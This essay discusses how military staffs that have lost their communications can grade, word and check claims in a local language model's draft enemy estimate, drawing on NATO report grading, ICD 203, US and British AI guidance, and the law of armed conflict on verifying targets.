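Intelligence officers have always had to pass on reports they couldn't confirm, and have established ways to indicate doubt. A cut-off staff can apply most of those methods to a local model's draft. Recent American rules on generative AI are less helpful because they require users to verify the output and don't cover users who can't. The law of armed conflict deals with incomplete information, but its duty to verify applies when an estimate supports an attack.

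### Grading the source and the information separately

NATO armies grade a report with a letter for the source and a number for the information. Valentina Dragos posted the definitions of these grades on a research forum. They come from the 2003 edition of STANAG 2511, NATO's standard for intelligence reports, and later editions may word them differently.

The letters run from A, a tried and trusted source, through B (usually reliable), C (fairly reliable) and D (wrong more often than not) to E, a source that has proved to deserve no confidence. F is for a source nobody has used before. The number 1 means other sources confirm the information, 2 means it is probably true, 3 possibly true, 4 doubtful and 5 improbable. A 6 means its truth cannot be judged. Officers assign the two grades independently, so B6 means that a usually reliable source has reported something whose truth cannot be judged.

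A newly issued local model starts at grade F. A known-answer test can improve the grade, but a single grade for the whole model would mislead. A model that does well on American doctrine and badly on enemy organisation might deserve a B for the first and a C for the second. An update or a switch to a more compressed version returns the grade to F, because the result is a source the staff have not used before.

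The letters also fit badly because a model has no access of its own to the events it describes. An officer who grades a human informant asks how that person could know. The informant's wording often helps, since people tend to distinguish what they saw from what they heard from others. The model's tone doesn't show where a claim came from, and its statement about the wood only repeats the 0600 observer's report. The staff should therefore grade the observer, and grade the model only for claims that come from its memory or its own reasoning.

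| Claim in the draft | What the staff should grade | Plausible grade | What the grade doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy battalion has 31 tanks | The model's memory | C2, if a stored handbook agrees | The model may have learned the figure from that handbook |
| At 0600 it was in a wood 40 km away | The original observer's report | B2, for a usually reliable crew | The report's age |
| It could arrive in two hours | The reported position and the road speed, separately | None for the sum | The other routes it could take |
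| It will wait for dark, then attack | The model's judgement | F6 | Whether the reasons are any good |

A 6 is a more accurate grade for the claim about nightfall than the 3 that a literal reading of the 2003 definitions would give it. Under those definitions, a 3 goes to new information that doesn't conflict with the enemy's known pattern of behaviour, and officers may use a 6 only when no higher grade is possible. But a language model produces likely text, so its predictions will usually fit the known pattern whether or not they are true. A human agent's report that fits the pattern gives the claim weak support, because the agent could have reported something else, whereas the model's prediction does little more than restate the pattern.

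The definition of a rating of 1 is stricter and helps the staff more. The officer must be certain that the confirming information comes from a different source. That excludes circular reporting and confirmation from a second model that may have been trained on the same manuals.

### Stating doubt in words

The grades suit single reports, while an estimate is mostly conclusions. For conclusions, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015, since amended), usually called ICD 203, binds the American intelligence community, including designated parts of other departments. A battalion staff can use it as a writing standard even where it doesn't bind them directly.

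ICD 203 requires analysts to separate the underlying information from their assumptions and judgements. Analysts should also state an assumption openly when it bridges an important gap in the information. The model's draft for the battalion mixes information (a drone crew reported tanks in the wood at 0600), an assumption (the tanks are still there at 0900) and a judgement (the enemy will wait for dark). Rewriting it under these three headings would expose the assumption that the tanks are still there, which most needs watching.

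The directive also fixes the meaning of words for likelihood. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45%, "likely" means 55 to 80%, "very likely" means 80 to 95% and "almost certain" means 95 to 99%. An accepted claim with a residual error of 20% is on the border between likely and very likely, although the draft would probably state it as fact. A model's "very likely" isn't based on a measured probability, and six matching answers out of ten don't mean the answer has a 60% chance of being correct. The officer has to choose the word himself, using the unit's test results where they exist.

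Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes how good the evidence and reasoning are, and analysts may not state both in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University found that the guidance still did not clearly define confidence levels after repeated revisions, and that readers struggled with them. A tired commander may learn more from the reason for the doubt than from a confidence level: "The enemy will probably wait for dark. We have had no report of him since 0600, and this rests on three earlier attacks."

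Under ICD 203, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements merely to reduce the risk of being wrong, even when evidence is missing, and they apply the standards in a way that suits the time available. They have to identify gaps in the evidence, consider alternatives and name the signs that would change their minds, all of which a staff can do without a communications link.

A staff can't meet the requirement to describe the sources behind a judgement when the judgement comes from a model's memory. In Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*, two Air Force intelligence and planning staffs pose the open research question of how to verify that a language model complies with ICD 203, including traceability to its sources. The same page describes a 2025 thesis by Andrew Keith, who had ChatGPT and DeepSeek classify the political objectives of past wars. ChatGPT agreed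 with a human research team in 60% of cases and DeepSeek in 53%. Classifying past wars is a different task from making a tactical estimate, and agreement isn't the same as accuracy, but these results are discouraging for a tool that is supposed to meet an analytic standard.

### What the American AI rules say about checking

The plainest instruction is in the Department of the Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024). Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer, wrote that users "should distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". Users are responsible for the products and decisions they make with a model's help and should label any document that contains its output. The memo stays in effect until the Army replaces it or makes it part of a regulation, which may already have happened.

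Read strictly, Garciga's instruction requires a cut-off staff to leave out whatever it cannot verify. But he wrote "should", discouraged commands from banning these tools, told them to weigh benefits against risks, and made them responsible for reducing the risk that remains. Commanders could reasonably conclude that they may use an unchecked claim if they label it and knowingly accept the risk. The memo doesn't settle which reading is right, because Garciga didn't address users who have no means of checking.

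The Marine Corps issued a firmer rule in January 2026. Its *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) makes all personnel responsible for verifying any output from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's shared AI platform, before they use it for official purposes. If a staff saves a GenAI.mil draft at 0630 and the link fails at 0700, the staff still has to verify the draft but no longer has the means to do so. The message contains no exception. Marines may keep using other approved systems such as CamoGPT. A command that wants to field its own system needs approval from the Deputy Commandant for Information, and the approval process would be a good time to ask how the unit will check the model offline.

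Both rules suit office work better than work in a command post. GenAI.mil handles sensitive unclassified information, while a current enemy position would normally be classified. According to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026), officials don't intend the platform's models for combat, and the department is developing separate tools for classified networks. Even so, nine writers at XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. The department says this normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Officers who learn to work this way will probably expect something similar in the field.

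The Pentagon tells users that Gemini on GenAI.mil is checked against Google Search to make its outputs reliable. An offline model has no such check, so an officer who trusts it as much as he trusted Gemini at his desk will be relying on a safeguard he no longer has.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. Small Wars Journal (2026) noted that the new text keeps the language on human accountability but drops the requirement for several layers of review before deployment. Units may therefore have to do more of the testing themselves.

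NSPM-11 orders agencies to make sure that no company can switch off or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. A local model meets that requirement well, but its answers may still be wrong. The memorandum also requires testing for reliability and robustness, which it defines as keeping up performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Losing the link is one such circumstance, so testers could fairly read this as an instruction to test a system with its connection cut.

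The White House gave the department until 3 September 2026 to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, and set the same deadline for a government policy on AI in national security systems. Standard methods for testing such systems were due on 3 October. There seems to have been no news coverage of a revised directive. Solomon argues in *Regulating LLMs in Warfare* that Directive 3000.09 doesn't fully cover language models that shape decisions before anybody fires, and that no enforceable American standard does.

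Solomon proposes that a lieutenant colonel or more senior officer approve a model's output in strategic or crisis-sensitive planning, and that a log include the prompt, the output and the reason for approval. A lieutenant colonel usually commands a battalion, so if the Pentagon applied this rule to battalions, the commander could sign without calling anybody. The signature would establish who is responsible but add no evidence about the wood, and a staff might mistake the approved draft for a checked one.

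A rule for software comes closer to what a cut-off staff needs. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified input until they have reviewed and tested it, and to record which models and versions they used. "Unverified" could be an equally useful formal status for claims in an estimate. The rest of the instruction transfers less well, because a programmer can run the code on the same laptop and see whether it fails, but no test on the laptop can confirm where the tanks are.

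The rules do support checking estimates later. The Department of the Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) requires system owners to capture prompts and outputs in a traceable form and keep those that qualify as records. The Army wrote it for archives and information requests, but on a local machine the same log would let a staff re-check the model's claims when the link returns. The memo assigns this duty to system owners, so a unit should find out before deployment whether its local model saves prompts and outputs.

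### British and NATO rules

The main British text is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, known as JSP 936, whose November 2024 version appears to be current. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* summarises it as requiring AI use to follow national and international law and five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, a guide by the law firm Burges Salmon, explains that the relevant people must understand AI systems and their outputs, and that defence organisations must assess the ethical risks of a use to decide who may approve it.

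NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. They include lawfulness, accountability, traceability and reliability.

These principles do not settle what staff should do when a unit loses its communications. An officer may understand exactly how a model works and know that it is using a three-hour-old report, but be unable to check whether the report is still accurate. British risk assessments could fill this gap if whoever approves a local model also decides in advance how staff may use its output when the links are down.

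### The legal duty to verify a target

The law doesn't require a staff to verify its whole estimate. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian person or object. That rule doesn't cover whether the enemy has 31 tanks or 40.

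Suppose the draft also says that the enemy is using a farm 12 kilometres up the road as a fuel point. The claim comes from a 0600 report, and it is now 0900. An artillery battery within radio range could hit the farm, but if the claim is wrong, the shells may kill a family there.

On one reading, the law demands less of a staff that has lost communications, so an officer who couldn't reach division has not broken the rule by failing to consult it. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations, and that commanders have to decide on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Several other states made similar declarations.

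The standard of judging people by what they could know is older than the protocol. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had expected a Soviet pursuit that never came, and the judges assessed his decision by how the situation appeared to him at the time.

The battalion has less leeway under this reading than it may seem. Its drone can reach the farm in 12 minutes, so looking is still feasible unless jamming or enemy fire prevents it. A staff that has switched off a working terminal to avoid detection is in a weaker legal position than one whose terminal is broken. The danger to the command post counts as a military consideration, but someone has to weigh it against a message that takes two seconds to send. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal wrote that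 commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets. On that view the duty begins before the link fails, and an army that issues local models because it expects to lose its links should also prepare ways to check the models' estimates.

The competing reading is that unresolved doubt calls for restraint, even when a staff has a good reason for not resolving it. Article 52 of the protocol requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a house or other normally civilian object is not being used for military action. Article 50 requires them to presume, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian. The staff would therefore have to treat the farm as a civilian house until it had evidence otherwise, and a jammed radio is not evidence of military use.

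These readings conflict less than they appear to because they govern different decisions. Feasibility determines how much checking the staff must do, and the presumption governs what they may do afterward. Losing the link excuses the staff from calling division, but it does not resolve the doubt about the farm.

When holding fire puts soldiers in danger, the presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt can conflict with the commander's duty to protect his troops. Britain declared that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information, and that it doesn't override this duty. Others would apply it at a lower level of doubt. Additional Protocol I gives no percentage, so a remaining 20% chance of error doesn't by itself make an attack lawful or unlawful.

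The United States signed the protocol but has not ratified it, so Article 57 doesn't bind it as treaty law. It accepts a duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual lists verifying targets as one of them. Under a July 2023 revision to the manual, commanders must also presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. That is close to the protocol's position, and an American battalion at the farm would face much the same question as a British one.

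Neither text addresses language models, so applying them to a model's output is inference. The model has no information about the farm beyond the 0600 report, so its fluent paragraph adds nothing to what the commander can reasonably know. Its measured error rate does matter, because a commander who knew the model was wrong about a third of the time on such questions would find it hard to call his reliance on it reasonable. The staff should not ask a small model to do the legal check either, since the smallest models in the WARBENCH tests missed most of the legal constraints that applied.

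Tanks are military objectives wherever they are, so the doubt is whether they are still in the wood. If they have left, the battery would be shelling an empty wood or whoever has taken shelter there. The law forbids attacks that aren't directed at a specific military objective, and it requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective.

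### Command without communications

Losing contact doesn't take away a commander's authority. The US Army's approach, mission command, gives subordinates a purpose and the freedom to decide how to achieve it, so they can act when they can't reach their superiors. Its principles in the Army's 2019 doctrine include mutual trust, a clear statement of the commander's intent, disciplined initiative and the acceptance of risk. Britain and NATO teach versions of the same approach.

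Mission command allows a battalion commander to act on an unverified estimate. It assumes he knows the local situation better than headquarters does, and the battalion's language model can weaken that assumption without anybody noticing. If his picture of the enemy comes from the model's draft, he may be acting on old division reports that he mistakes for local knowledge. His staff can guard against this by marking which parts of the estimate come from the battalion's own scouts and log.

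Armies also plan for losing their radios. A PACE plan lists a unit's primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means of communication, for example satellite, high-frequency radio, a relay through a neighbouring unit and a motorcycle messenger, so everyone knows in advance which comes next. A staff could write a similar plan for its checks. For the enemy's position, the primary check might be division's live feed, the alternate a text to division and the contingency a drone flight. The emergency entry would be to mark the position as unverified and draw the growing circle around the wood. The published AI rules don't require such a plan, but it would take an hour to write and would use a format that every officer already knows.

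### Whether staffs practise this

Public accounts of AI training are mostly about getting people to use the tools. The Department of War says its GenAI.mil sessions are designed to "build confidence". Major Christopher Clark, who leads the Marine Corps' work on AI, told a conference in July 2026 that training drives adoption and makes people comfortable with the technology, according to MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*. This emphasis makes sense when hesitant users are missing out on a useful tool, but in a cut-off command post the more common danger may be that staff accept too much of what the model produces. Neither account mentions practice at rejecting a plausible wrong answer.

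The Army's 2025 records memo requires all personnel to complete yearly training in security, sensitive information, cyber awareness and record-keeping. It also calls for awareness of responsible AI use but names no course in judging a model's output. NSPM-11 ordered an AI curriculum for national security staff, due by 3 October 2026, covering the capabilities and limitations of AI systems. The curriculum could include offline practice, though the order doesn't mention it.

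Field exercises cut communications links, but the published accounts don't report how many of a model's errors a staff caught. The Army could measure this by adding a test with planted false claims to exercises it already runs.
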